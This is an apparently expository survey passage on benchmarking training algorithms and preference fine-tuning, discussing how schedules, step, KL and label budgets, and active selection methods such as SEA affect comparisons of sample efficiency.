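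Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) show in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* that schedule length alone can make an algorithm look slower. They trained an image classifier with AdamW for either 186,666 or 233,333 steps. They tried the same 100 settings at each length, found that the same one was best for both, and repeated it with 20 seeds. The runs differed only in the cosine schedule, which was stretched to fit the longer run.

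The median error was 22.7% for the shorter run and 22.6% for the longer one, a difference hard to detect amid the variation between seeds. Yet the longer run's curve lagged for much of training. Its learning rate was still about 10% of its peak when the shorter run ended, ignoring the warm-up. A reader who mistook the curves for those of two different algorithms could conclude that one needed 25% more steps to reach almost the same result.

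A shared step budget can favor the method whose settings were tuned for it. Suppose researchers tune a new method for 500 steps and take the baseline's recipe from a paper that trained for 2,000. If they stop the baseline at step 500 without changing its cosine schedule, its learning rate is still at 85% of its peak. If they compress the schedule but keep the same peak rate, that rate may be too low for a short run. At 2,000 steps, the baseline would have the advantage, because the new method's settings might make it improve quickly and then plateau early.

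### Steps, time and targets in AlgoPerf

Dahl and colleagues introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how quickly training algorithms reach a target on several tasks on the same hardware. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, report new results for 13 submissions on nine tasks. Each submission had to use the same configuration on every task, except for the batch size. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a submission that was fastest on every task would score 1.

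Kasimbeg and colleagues ranked the submissions by time, then scored them again by the number of steps they took to reach the targets. The top four submissions kept their places, as did those in eighth and last place. The other seven each moved by one place.

| Submission | Rank by time | Rank by steps | Score by time | Score by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 5 | 6 (tied) | 0.44 | 0.39 |
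| Muon (PyTorch) | 6 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW (JAX) | 7 | 6 (tied) | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Cautious NAdamW (JAX) | 9 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Muon (JAX) | 10 | 9 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Lion (PyTorch) | 11 | 12 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 12 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The score of the JAX version of Muon rose because its updates are effective but slow to compute. On one task, each of its steps took nearly twice as long as the reference submission's. DiLoCo's score rose the most, from 0.13 to 0.17, but it ranked last under both measures.

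The small changes in rank are weak evidence that steps and time are interchangeable. A submission that missed a target within the time limit counted as a failure under both measures, even if it would have reached the target in relatively few steps. Submissions also chose their own batch sizes, so the step scores do not measure how many examples each one used.

Changing the stopping point had a much larger effect. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10% easier, AdEMAMix rose from twelfth place to second, and another version of it fell from second to seventh. The 10% change eased the targets more on some tasks than on others, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on the stopping point researchers choose.

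The version that originally came second also shows how a schedule can change what an experiment tests. AdEMAMix adds a long-term average of past gradients to AdamW, and this version introduced it gradually over 500,000 steps. The training runs were much too short for that, so the average had almost no influence and the version was in effect a well-tuned AdamW.

### What happened when researchers matched the budgets

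*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) used supervised rather than preference fine-tuning to teach models to draw random numbers from a requested distribution. Its "soft-target" method gives the model the exact probabilities of the possible next tokens, and its "hard-target" method gives it one randomly drawn answer at a time. Because a single draw contains much less information, hard-target training ran for 1,988 steps and soft-target training for 189.

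Baldelli and colleagues retrained four models with soft targets for 2,016 steps, matching the hard-target training budget, to separate the effect of the method from that of training length. Soft and hard targets then produced about equal accuracy at drawing numbers. The extra steps also removed some of the soft-target method's apparent benefits. After the short soft-target run, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model spread 90% of its probability over a median of 211 possible first tokens when given open-ended prompts, such as requests to name a random city. After the long run, the median was 54, below the hard-target model's 91. Baldelli and colleagues concluded that most of the differences in such tests came from the training budget.

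Baldelli and colleagues warn that "Equal steps do not mean equal information", because the longer soft-target run repeated the same exact probabilities many times. By one measure of accuracy, the soft-target method had already matched the hard-target method after about a tenth as many steps. This doesn't prove that the soft-target method learns faster, since they did not test the hard-target method with fewer steps.

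In another case, the leading method stayed ahead after researchers matched the budgets. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Kialy and Ben-Artzi, 2026) proposes a method for image models that selects which parts of the model to update. On 19 tasks, the method beat the best of six baselines by 4.0 points after 10 epochs and by 1.0 after 35. However, the baselines used training recipes designed for 100 epochs.

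On six of the tasks, Kialy and Ben-Artzi therefore trained the baselines separately for 10, 20, 30 and 35 epochs, fitting the schedule to each length and trying five learning rates. The new method still came first every time, but by only 0.7 to 1.0 points. The order of the baselines was very different from that in the original curves. Updating the whole model had been second worst after 10 epochs with the long recipe, but it was the best baseline when tuned for 10 epochs. Some of this change may reflect the smaller set of tasks, but it suggests that the original curves were a poor guide to how the baselines would perform in a short run.

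### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to train a separate run for each training budget, with the learning rate fully decayed by the end of each run. Each point on the resulting plot then shows what the method can achieve with that budget. Runs at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the maximum length together take as much compute as 2.5 full runs. Trying five learning rates at each length raises the total to 12.5, and repeating the best setting at each length with two more seeds brings it to 17.5 full runs per method. Online methods also need new labels for every run, whereas offline methods can reuse the same ones.

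A constant learning rate after the warm-up requires less compute, because the path of training does not depend on the planned length. Khorasani and colleagues used one when they compared variants of DPO after 52 and 104 updates, or one and two passes through the data. With the same seed and data order, a 52-update run follows the same path as the first half of a 104-update run. However, the noise in the updates never falls, so the final model may be worse than one trained with a decaying rate. Researchers can reduce this problem by starting a short run from each checkpoint and lowering the learning rate to zero during that run. Ten such runs, each a tenth as long as the main one, would double the compute used for training.

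Schedule-free methods also avoid a planned end point, by evaluating a running average of the model's parameters, which smooths out much of the noise without lowering the learning rate. Schedule-Free AdamW came first in the new AlgoPerf results, but the winning version reached only six of the nine targets and missed the one for language modelling. AlgoPerf has no preference fine-tuning task, so the method's success may not carry over.

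Researchers also need to tune every method with equal care and for the same goal. Giving each method the same number of trials helps, but the range of settings searched also matters. When Dahl and colleagues gave AdamW 20 trials in each of two reasonable ranges, its median error on one image task was 23.3% with the narrower range and 24.3% with the wider one. The number of trials can also change the ranking. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that DiLoCo did best with five or fewer trials, but NAdamW and Muon overtook it with more.

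Short trial runs can reduce the compute needed for tuning. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, results after 20% to 30% of training helped predict which DPO settings would do best at the end. Testing 16 settings for a quarter of the full length takes as much compute as four full runs. However, the setting that leads early may not finish best, so it is safer to complete several of the most promising runs.

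Finally, researchers should fix a stopping rule before they see the results, so that the choice of checkpoint doesn't favour any method. As in AlgoPerf, they could set a target win rate and a maximum number of labels, then record when each run first reaches the target and count any run that never does as a failure. Choosing the best checkpoint afterwards biases scores upward and can also change how methods rank. In Kialy and Ben-Artzi's experiments on 19 tasks, a baseline called SPT led the new method by 73.7% to 73.6% when each task used its best checkpoint, but the new method led by 73.1% to 72.7% at the end of training.

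## Experiments that plot progress against training steps or distance from the starting model

The first studies of DPO and online training plotted win rate against training steps, or reward against KL divergence. Neither training steps nor KL divergence measures how many preference labels were used, but readers can often work this out from the batch size and the source of the labels.

### DPO's first training curves

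Rafailov and colleagues included a win-rate curve when they introduced DPO in 2023. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, which contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in a pair of responses with one labelled as preferred. No standard starting model existed for this task, so they first fine-tuned Pythia on the preferred responses. GPT-4 then compared each checkpoint's responses with the preferred responses in the test data.

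The plot has one curve for each of several sampling temperatures. DPO reached its best win rate fairly quickly, and its improvement was about equally stable across temperatures. The win rate fell slightly late in training, and Rafailov and colleagues asked whether this was overoptimisation. Two 2024 studies, described below, make that more plausible, because results from offline training also peaked and then declined in both.

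With the default batch size of 64 pairs, 1,000 steps use 64,000 labels, and one pass through the dataset takes about 2,650 steps. This makes it easy to convert steps into labels early in training. But every curve on the plot is for DPO, so the plot can't show whether another method would have needed more labels. The plot's description also doesn't mention the number of runs or any error bars.

In a separate test on summaries, the instructions given to GPT-4 as judge changed which method won. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time with a simpler prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results, which gave results closer to people's preferences.

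### Online and offline training at equal steps

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to summarise Reddit posts, using offline and online DPO. Offline DPO used existing human preferences. In online DPO, the model being trained wrote two summaries of each post and a much larger PaLM 2 model chose between them. Gemini Pro, another Google model, judged checkpoints from 12,000 steps of training against the starting model.

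Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply around step 3,500, while online DPO's kept rising and took the lead after step 4,000. Guo and colleagues concluded that offline DPO had overfitted its fixed data. They don't report the number of runs or error bars for these curves, though they found the same pattern when they used PaLM 2 as a second judge.

Both methods trained on 128 pairs per step, but only online DPO kept receiving new labels. It had used 512,000 labels by step 4,000 and about 1.5 million by step 12,000. Offline DPO reused the human labels. Guo and colleagues do not give the size of that dataset, but if it held 100,000 pairs, offline DPO would have gone through it about five times by step 4,000 and about 15 times by the end.

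Until the curves crossed, offline DPO was ahead and had used no more labels than online DPO, so it was at least as sample-efficient for the win rates it reached before its decline. Online DPO's advantage was that it later reached higher win rates than offline DPO ever did, though it used a very large number of labels to do so. The two methods also used different kinds of labels, and half a million judgements from a language model may cost less than a much smaller number from people.

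The online method's advantage depended heavily on the labeller. Guo and colleagues repeated online DPO using smaller versions of PaLM 2 to choose the better summary. The table gives the win rates of the resulting models, as judged by Gemini Pro.

| Labeller | Against starting model | Against offline DPO | Against reinforcement learning from human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 82.3% | 35.8% | 50.4% |
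| Small | 86.9% | 46.7% | 63.9% |
| Large | 95.2% | 82.1% | 87.5% |

Online DPO lost to offline DPO with either of the smaller labellers, because fresh responses with poor labels were not enough to beat human labels. Label quality also mattered in a test with a fixed reward model. Online DPO with labels from that reward model won fewer than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with labels directly from the large PaLM 2.

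Human raters compared the best online checkpoint with the best offline one, so offline DPO's late collapse did not affect the result. They preferred the online model's summaries 63.7% of the time and the offline model's 7.7% of the time, and called the rest ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives online DPO a win rate of 78%. Online training also made responses much longer, but raters still gave the online model higher scores among summaries of similar length.

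Guo and colleagues found that the model's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 labels. They considered this far too many labels for one person to supply when adapting a model to their own preferences.

Later claims of faster learning use other units. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, replaced the labeller's choice between two responses with a numerical score for each. They say this improves learning efficiency and produces better models than online AI feedback, with GPT-4-Turbo as one of the judges. A score can carry more information than a choice, so a fair comparison requires knowing how many judgements each method requested and what each judgement cost. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) is more explicit. It trains Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research experiments,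 using written feedback from the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, and reports how many samples the stronger model had to assess and how much performance improved.

### Distance as a budget

Plotting results against KL divergence from the starting model avoids the problem that one method's steps may be larger than another's. Suppose the starting model opens 1% of its responses with a certain phrase, and training makes it do so every time but changes nothing else. The KL divergence is then $\log 100$, or about 4.6, whether the change took ten steps or 10,000. If two methods reach the same KL divergence, the one with the higher win rate has gained more from the same amount of change.

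Rafailov and colleagues made such a comparison in 2023, on a task where they knew the true reward. A GPT-2 model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and an existing sentiment classifier scored the results. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings. Ranking these by score gave six labelled pairs per opening, or 150,000 in total. These pairs hold less information than 150,000 independent labels would, because four continuations can be ranked in only 24 ways, while six independent labels have 64 possible outcomes.

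"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" compares methods across 22 training runs, measuring reward and KL divergence from the starting model every 100 steps until convergence. DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that learned from the sentiment classifier's scores directly instead of from a learned reward model. Most runs used different settings, such as four values of $\beta$ for DPO and four target KL divergences for PPO. They show how each method performs over a range of KL divergences, but not how much a result would change with another seed.

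The plot also doesn't show the large differences in how much data the methods used. DPO trained on 64 pairs per step by default, and PPO on 1,024 responses, so in the 100 steps between measurements DPO processed 6,400 pairs and PPO 102,400 responses. PPO's ordinary reward model had already trained on the preference pairs for three epochs before PPO's first step. Two points at the same KL divergence could therefore reflect very different numbers of labels.

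### Why online training did better at equal distance

In 2024, Tang and colleagues used the same kind of plot to compare online and offline training with an identical loss. Their method was IPO, a relative of DPO. With $\rho_\theta$ defined as for DPO, a common form of its loss is

$$\left(\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

DPO's loss always falls as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, while IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap and rises beyond it.

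The trained models had 770 million parameters. The golden model, which had 11 billion, labelled their data and judged the results on 2,048 prompts from the training set. With that many prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.1 points. The KL divergence on the horizontal axis was also noisy, because it was estimated from one response to each of only 256 prompts. The baseline was a model trained online against the golden model itself, so it received better feedback than any of the methods being compared.

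On all four datasets (summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat), the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its peak was higher on every dataset. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters for the online runs but pooled offline runs with different learning rates, penalty strengths and lengths (4,000 or 20,000 steps). The result is stronger because offline training had more chances to do well. They call the overall gap statistically significant, although several of the plots they used to explain it come from single runs.

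They then tested five possible explanations. One was that online training uses a wider variety of responses. To check this, they saved every pair from an online run and reused the pairs for offline training, both in their original order and shuffled. The original order reproduced the online run, apart from small numerical differences, and a small amount of shuffling did no harm. After full shuffling, the results were little better than those of ordinary offline training, except on the chat dataset, where they came much closer to the online results. The prompts, responses and labels were the same in both cases, so matching the number of labels does not guarantee similar learning. The order matters because each pair in an online run comes from a model close to the one it is about to update.

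Another possibility was that the stored responses were too poor. Tang and colleagues replaced them with pairs generated by fully trained online models and labelled by the golden model. Offline training on these pairs for up to 20,000 steps produced models only slightly better than the starting model and much worse than the ones that had generated the pairs.

The third explanation was that online training benefits from a better classifier, since it uses a separate preference model to choose between responses. These preference models were more accurate than language models of the same size. But among the offline runs, accuracy on preference pairs had little relation to win rate. Models trained online often ranked fewer than half of the original pairs correctly and still wrote better responses.

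The gap also remained with a loss closer to supervised fine-tuning and with larger models. Offline training did improve with data that resembled the starting model's own responses, which imitates the first stage of an online run.

### What a KL budget leaves out

Tang and colleagues started both methods with the same golden labels, so their result shows that online training got more out of a fixed dataset. They would have had to repeat the experiment with datasets of several sizes to find out how many labels each method needs to reach a given win rate.

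They also say that they did not treat computing as a main factor, although online training needs more of it. An extreme case shows how little KL divergence has to do with cost. If the starting model writes $n$ responses to every prompt and a reward model picks the best, the KL divergence of the chosen responses from the starting model is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Choosing the best of 128 responses gives a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 3.9 nats, and the language model needs no further training. But each answer requires generating 128 responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that this approach performed about as well as DPO on dialogue, but considered it impractical because of the extra generation.

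### Fresh responses and repeated updates

The shuffling experiment suggests that responses lose value as the model changes. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by varying how often the model wrote new responses. "On-policy" responses are ones written by the current version of the model. Every update used 64 responses, but the model wrote between 64 and 256 at a time. Writing 64 at a time kept every update on-policy, while a set of 256 lasted four updates, so the last update used responses written three updates earlier.

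Every update used 64 responses once, so versions compared at the same step had used the same number of responses. A reward model trained in advance scored all the responses, so no version used extra preference labels. Training steps are therefore a fair basis for comparing learning speed, though the vertical axis showed reward or response length rather than win rate.

In one task, the preference data favoured the shortest responses, which the starting model rarely wrote. PPO learned to write shorter responses faster when it trained on fresher ones, meaning those the model had generated more recently. In another task, the best length was the average length in the data, about 203, and freshness made little difference. Freshness made more difference in a third task, where Tajwar and colleagues truncated most of the responses in the preference data, so that the data no longer resembled the starting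 model's writing. Fresh responses also helped two other reinforcement learning methods train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on general instructions, with a reward model judging the results instead of people.

One proposed explanation is that a model has to move far from its starting point when the best responses are unlikely at the start. Each update makes slightly better responses more common, and fresh samples let the next update build on them. When good responses are already common, the model doesn't have to move as far, and older samples remain useful.

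Tajwar and colleagues also tried updating the model several times on each batch of responses. On the task that rewarded short responses, PPO learned about as well per update with eight updates per batch as with one, while needing only an eighth as many new responses. A simpler method, which trains the model to imitate the best of several responses, improved with two updates per batch but could get worse with more. PPO limits the influence of responses that the current model has become much more or less likely to write. The simpler method has no such limit, so repeated updates pull the model back towards the older version that wrote the responses.

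In a small artificial problem, more updates per batch generally slowed learning, but five updates led to faster learning than two, and ten to faster learning than seven. Results from a single number of updates per batch would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of reusing batches in general.

### When steps cost the same but runs are few

Brown and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with their KL-regularised Q-learning method under almost ideal conditions for a comparison by step. The Q-learning method learns to predict the value of each possible next token and derives the model's probabilities from those values. Both methods started from the same one-billion-parameter models and used the same reward models. Each run generated 75,000 responses in batches of 192 and made four passes over each batch, for a total of about 1,560 updates. Training on summaries took 5 hours 16 minutes with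 both methods, and training on dialogue took 4 hours 34 minutes with Q-learning and 4 hours 32 minutes with PPO.

Equal steps meant equal numbers of responses, nearly equal time and no difference in labels. The curves plot reward after subtracting the KL penalty. They ended at similar heights, though the new method sometimes lagged on dialogue. It might have done better with settings tuned for it, since Brown and colleagues used settings that others had tuned for PPO.

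They also trained both methods with a range of KL penalties and plotted final reward against KL divergence. Reward rose and fell irregularly as the divergence grew, and they attributed most of the differences between the methods to training noise. They lacked the computing power for many repeated runs. Matching the computation per step made the comparison fair, but they still could not detect a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

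One of their side experiments again shows that early progress can be misleading. A parameter called $\lambda$ controls how much the method's value estimates rely on the reward for the whole response rather than on its own predictions along the way. Setting $\lambda$ above the default of 0.95 sometimes sped up early learning, but the default was at or near the best overall.

### Why the best data depends on the model

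By 2024, the evidence seemed to favour training a model on its own responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found exceptions. They trained three models with DPO for two rounds, and in each round used either stored responses from a public dataset or new responses from the model itself. Both kinds of data used the same prompts, and a small preference model, PairRM, labelled all the responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

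| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own responses than from stored ones. Zephyr did best with stored responses first and its own second. Phi-2 did slightly better with stored responses throughout, but the table has no error bars. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.8 points from prompt sampling alone, so only the larger of Phi-2's differences are likely to be meaningful.

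Sun and colleagues describe a model's own responses as three times as effective as stored ones for Llama-3 and 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. These figures are ratios of the gains in win rate after one round, and they do not mean that Llama-3 would need a third as many labels. In these ratios, a percentage point gained near 8% also counts the same as one gained near 30%. Converting the win rates into reward gaps with the Bradley-Terry formula changes the ratios to about 2.8 and 0.5, which leaves the direction of both results the same. Estimating the difference in labels needed would require win rates at several points within each round.

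Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A weak model rarely writes good responses, so it learns little from comparing two of its own and more from varied responses by other models. Once it can write good responses, their quality matters more than their variety. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama-3, which were better than the stored responses but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses added 5.4 points, while the stored responses added 12.7. After a first round on stored responses, the Llama-3 responses added 8.6 points, while more stored responses added 3.0.

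This seems to conflict with the finding by Tajwar and colleagues that fresh responses help most when good ones are rare. But the experiments differed in how often the model wrote new responses. Tajwar and colleagues replaced them every few updates, so small improvements could accumulate. Sun and colleagues collected them once per round, and their stored data came partly from much stronger models. A weak model may need either frequent new samples or good examples from elsewhere, but neither study tested both in one experiment.

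Sun and colleagues also propose a way to choose the data before training. For each prompt, PairRM compares two of the model's own responses with two stored ones, and whichever kind wins more often becomes the training data. The method chose the more effective data in eight of the nine cases in their main DPO experiments. It requires four comparisons per prompt, which should also be counted as labels if people make them.

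## Experiments that plot win rate against preference labels

Plotting win rate against the number of preference labels lets a reader measure sample efficiency directly. Most experiments that use this axis test active selection, in which the method chooses which prompts and responses to send to the labeller instead of picking them at random. The experiments differ widely in how often they test the model, how many runs they make and how far they extrapolate their curves.

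### Selecting pairs by certainty

An early example is *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), which used DPO to train two models of about 800 million parameters. One continued film reviews in a positive tone, and the other summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results.

The paper's main selection rule uses the reward that a DPO model implies, $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \rho_\theta(y)$. The model generates two responses to each of several thousand prompts, and GPT-4 labels the 128 pairs with the largest difference $|\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)|$. These are the pairs that the model ranks most confidently, and DPO gives the most weight to confident mistakes. If the implied rewards differ by 2, the pair gets a weight of 0.88 in the update when GPT-4's label contradicts the model's ranking and 0.12 when it matches. A pair with equal implied rewards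 gets 0.5 either way. The confidently ranked pairs therefore have a larger average weight than evenly rated pairs only if the model ranks more than half of them wrongly. The paper found many confident errors among the selected pairs, while random selection produced a fairly even mix.

Another rule selected prompts with high entropy, meaning the model's responses to them were hard to predict. A combined rule filtered prompts by entropy and then selected pairs by certainty.

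Each time 128 labels were added, training restarted from the original model. For film reviews, it made 50 passes over all the labels collected so far, and for summaries it made 70. With 64 labels per update, the film-review model received 100 updates at 128 labels and 600 at 768. Each point on the curve therefore comes from a complete training run on that number of labels, rather than a checkpoint from an unfinished run.

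The table gives the average win rate over nine seeds, with its standard error in percentage points. Each evaluation used 1,024 test prompts. The baseline was the starting model in the film review task and human-written summaries in the summarization task.

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Certainty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67% ± 1.2 | 68% ± 1.1 | 68% ± 0.3 | 68% ± 0.4 |
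| | 256 | 76% ± 0.8 | 74% ± 0.9 | 82% ± 0.5 | 81% ± 0.7 |
| | 512 | 84% ± 0.4 | 84% ± 0.9 | 87% ± 0.7 | 89% ± 0.6 |
| | 768 | 88% ± 0.4 | 89% ± 0.4 | 90% ± 0.4 | 92% ± 0.5 |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% ± 0.8 | 51% ± 1.3 | 52% ± 1.2 | 53% ± 0.6 |
| | 256 | 55% ± 1.0 | 57% ± 1.0 | 56% ± 1.2 | 55% ± 1.0 |
| | 384 | 55% ± 0.9 | 56% ± 1.7 | 58% ± 1.0 | 59% ± 0.7 |
| | 512 | 56% ± 1.2 | 58% ± 1.0 | 60% ± 0.9 | 59% ± 1.0 |

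The first batch is a check on the experiment. Before training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so every implied reward difference is zero and the certainty rule has no basis for selecting examples. As expected, certainty and random selection produced nearly equal win rates for this batch, although their standard errors differed by a factor of four, which the paper doesn't explain.

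With 256 labels on film reviews, certainty-based selection led random selection by 6 points. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.5^2}$, or 0.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 8. With 512 labels on summaries, the lead was 4 points with a standard error of 1.5, and the interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.2. Because the paper rounds win rates to whole points, the unrounded summary lead could be as small as 3 points, which would fall just short of significance. The table also contains 18 comparisons between random selection and another rule after the first batch, and correcting for that many leaves the film-review lead significant but not the summary lead.

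Because each seed repeated the whole process, these standard errors include the luck of which pairs a run happened to label.

### How many labels certainty saved

To turn the film-review result into a saving, a reader has to estimate when random selection would have reached 82%. It scored 76% with 256 labels and 84% with 512, so a straight line between those points crosses 82% at

$$256 + 256 \times \frac{82-76}{84-76} = 448 \text{ labels}.$$

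Certainty-based selection needed 256 labels, a ratio of 0.57. This estimate probably slightly overstates the advantage of certainty-based selection, because win-rate curves usually flatten as labels are added and would then cross 82% before the straight line does. If the win rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of labels, the crossing point is about 430 labels.

The saving was smaller at a higher target of 87%. Certainty reached it with 512 labels, and the same straight-line method gives about 704 for random selection, a ratio of 0.73. On summaries, the curve for random selection was almost flat from 256 to 512 labels, so a one-point error could shift where it crosses 60% by hundreds of labels. The summary data show only that random selection had not reached 60% by 512 labels.

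Certainty-based selection needs fewer labels but many more generated responses. For each batch of 128 labels, the film-review model generated two responses to each of 4,000 prompts, or 62.5 responses per label. The summary model generated 32 per label, while random selection needs only two. Reaching 82% on film reviews therefore took about 16,000 candidate responses with certainty-based selection and about 900 without it, or about 80 extra responses for each of the roughly 190 labels saved. The extra generation is worthwhile when an expert supplies the labels and the responses are one-line film reviews, but not when a cheap model judges long responses.

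The combined rule required far more computation because it estimates entropy from eight sampled responses per prompt. It needed about 540 responses per label on summaries and more than 1,500 on film reviews. It led the simpler rule by 2 points on film reviews with 512 and 768 labels, but had no consistent lead on summaries. The paper recommends using certainty alone.

The benefit may not carry over to newer models. Oh and colleagues tested a similar rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* and found little or no benefit over random selection.

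### When checkpoints are thousands of labels apart

*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) describes a method that chooses prompts where the model's uncertainty matters most. For each candidate response to a prompt, the method calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the chance that the response would beat one from the starting model. It then picks the prompts with the largest gap between the highest optimistic estimate and the highest pessimistic one. To measure uncertainty without storing several models, it switches off random parts of the network and checks how much the predictions change.

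Mehta and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of this method. If the reward is a linear function of $d$ features, then after $T$ labels the shortfall from the best possible reward is at most of order

$$\frac{d \log T}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels, ignoring the logarithm. A win-rate curve cannot directly test the guarantee, because the guarantee covers the prompt on which the model does worst and a win rate averages over prompts. In simulations with 500 comparisons, the method had the lowest error in both the worst and median cases.

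The language-model experiments compared active and random selection on eight combinations of model and dataset, using models from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels. GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's, showing each pair in both orders, and the win rate is the average of the two results. Active selection had a consistently higher win rate, especially later in training.

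Each update used 32 labelled pairs chosen from 96 prompts. Mehta and colleagues tested the model every 2,048 labels (64 updates) on two of the datasets and every 4,096 labels (128 updates) on the others. The film-review experiment described above would have finished well before the first test. Such a curve would not show a saving of a few hundred labels at the start, and any crossing point is uncertain by thousands of labels unless the reader interpolates.

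Mehta and colleagues describe their results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, and say that the cost of computing and labels kept them from running many seeds. They report a performance gain of more than 13% over baseline methods. Converting that gain into a number of labels saved would require a reliable slope for the random-selection curve, which is difficult to estimate from widely spaced, noisy points.

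Their quiz-show dataset shows that a model's behaviour can also change while its win-rate curve stays flat. The dataset ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Training barely improved the win rate, because practice on some trivia questions doesn't teach the answers to others. But the actively trained model more often declined to answer questions it would have got wrong, though still rarely.

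### Counting queries at several win rates

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring sample efficiency as a ratio of labels. It plots how many labeller queries each method needed to reach various win rates. The paper's method, SEA, needed a fifth to a half as many queries as online DPO with random responses.

SEA is based on Thompson sampling, an old strategy for learning by trial and error. The learner keeps many plausible guesses about the world, picks one at random and acts as if it were true. In SEA, the guesses are 20 small reward models that share one frozen network. Training proceeds as follows:

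1. The current language model writes 20 responses to a prompt.
2. SEA picks one of the reward models at random and takes the response it scores highest.
3. As the opponent, SEA takes the response for which the 20 reward models disagree most about the result of the comparison.
4. The labeller chooses between the two, and SEA updates both the reward models and the language model.

After the first 1,000 labels, SEA's reward models label about 30% of the pairs used to train the language model, much as AERO's do. SEA therefore trains the language model on about 1.4 pairs for each outside label, so methods compared at the same number of queries can differ in how many training examples they use. SEA also generates about 29 responses per outside label, compared with two for ordinary online DPO.

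The experiments used the Reddit summarisation task, Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and a budget of 50,000 labels. A reward model with 8 billion parameters provided the labels and also judged the results. SEA had the highest curve at all three model sizes and with each of three training losses, including DPO and IPO. The certainty rule from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* helped considerably with the smallest model but made almost no difference with the largest.

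A fivefold saving within this budget means SEA needed at most 10,000 labels to match online DPO's result with up to 50,000. All runs used a cosine learning-rate schedule. If online DPO reached the target near the end of its run, its learning rate had fallen almost to zero by then, while SEA's was still at about 90% of its peak after 10,000 labels. A separate 10,000-label run of SEA with its own schedule might have done even better, so the schedule probably didn't create SEA's advantage.

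Liu and colleagues ran every experiment three times and plotted standard errors, which are far shorter than 95% confidence intervals would be. The same result appeared across model sizes and losses, which is better evidence than any single pair of curves.

SEA performed best with both labellers, but the choice of labeller affected how the other methods ranked. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reward model with GPT-4o-mini, whose choices are less predictable, the certainty rule learned quickly at first but then fell behind ordinary online DPO. XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss, finished ahead of online DPO, although it had fallen short with the larger models in the main experiments.

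The choice of win rate on the vertical axis can also change which method looks best. Liu and colleagues compared three selection strategies using two win rates. The first measured the quality of the responses sent for labelling, which matters if the labellers are customers using the product. The second measured the latest model's performance on held-out prompts, which matters if the labellers are paid annotators. The strategy that chose both responses for their likely quality had the best win rate during labelling but improved most slowly on held-out prompts, because a model learns little about what makes a response bad from comparing two good ones.

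### A tenfold saving with simulated choices

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* that choosing comparisons by uncertainty could reach high performance with far fewer queries. They updated the reward model but kept the language model fixed. When Liu and colleagues later tested a version of this approach, it stopped improving once the reward model had learned all it could about the fixed model's responses.

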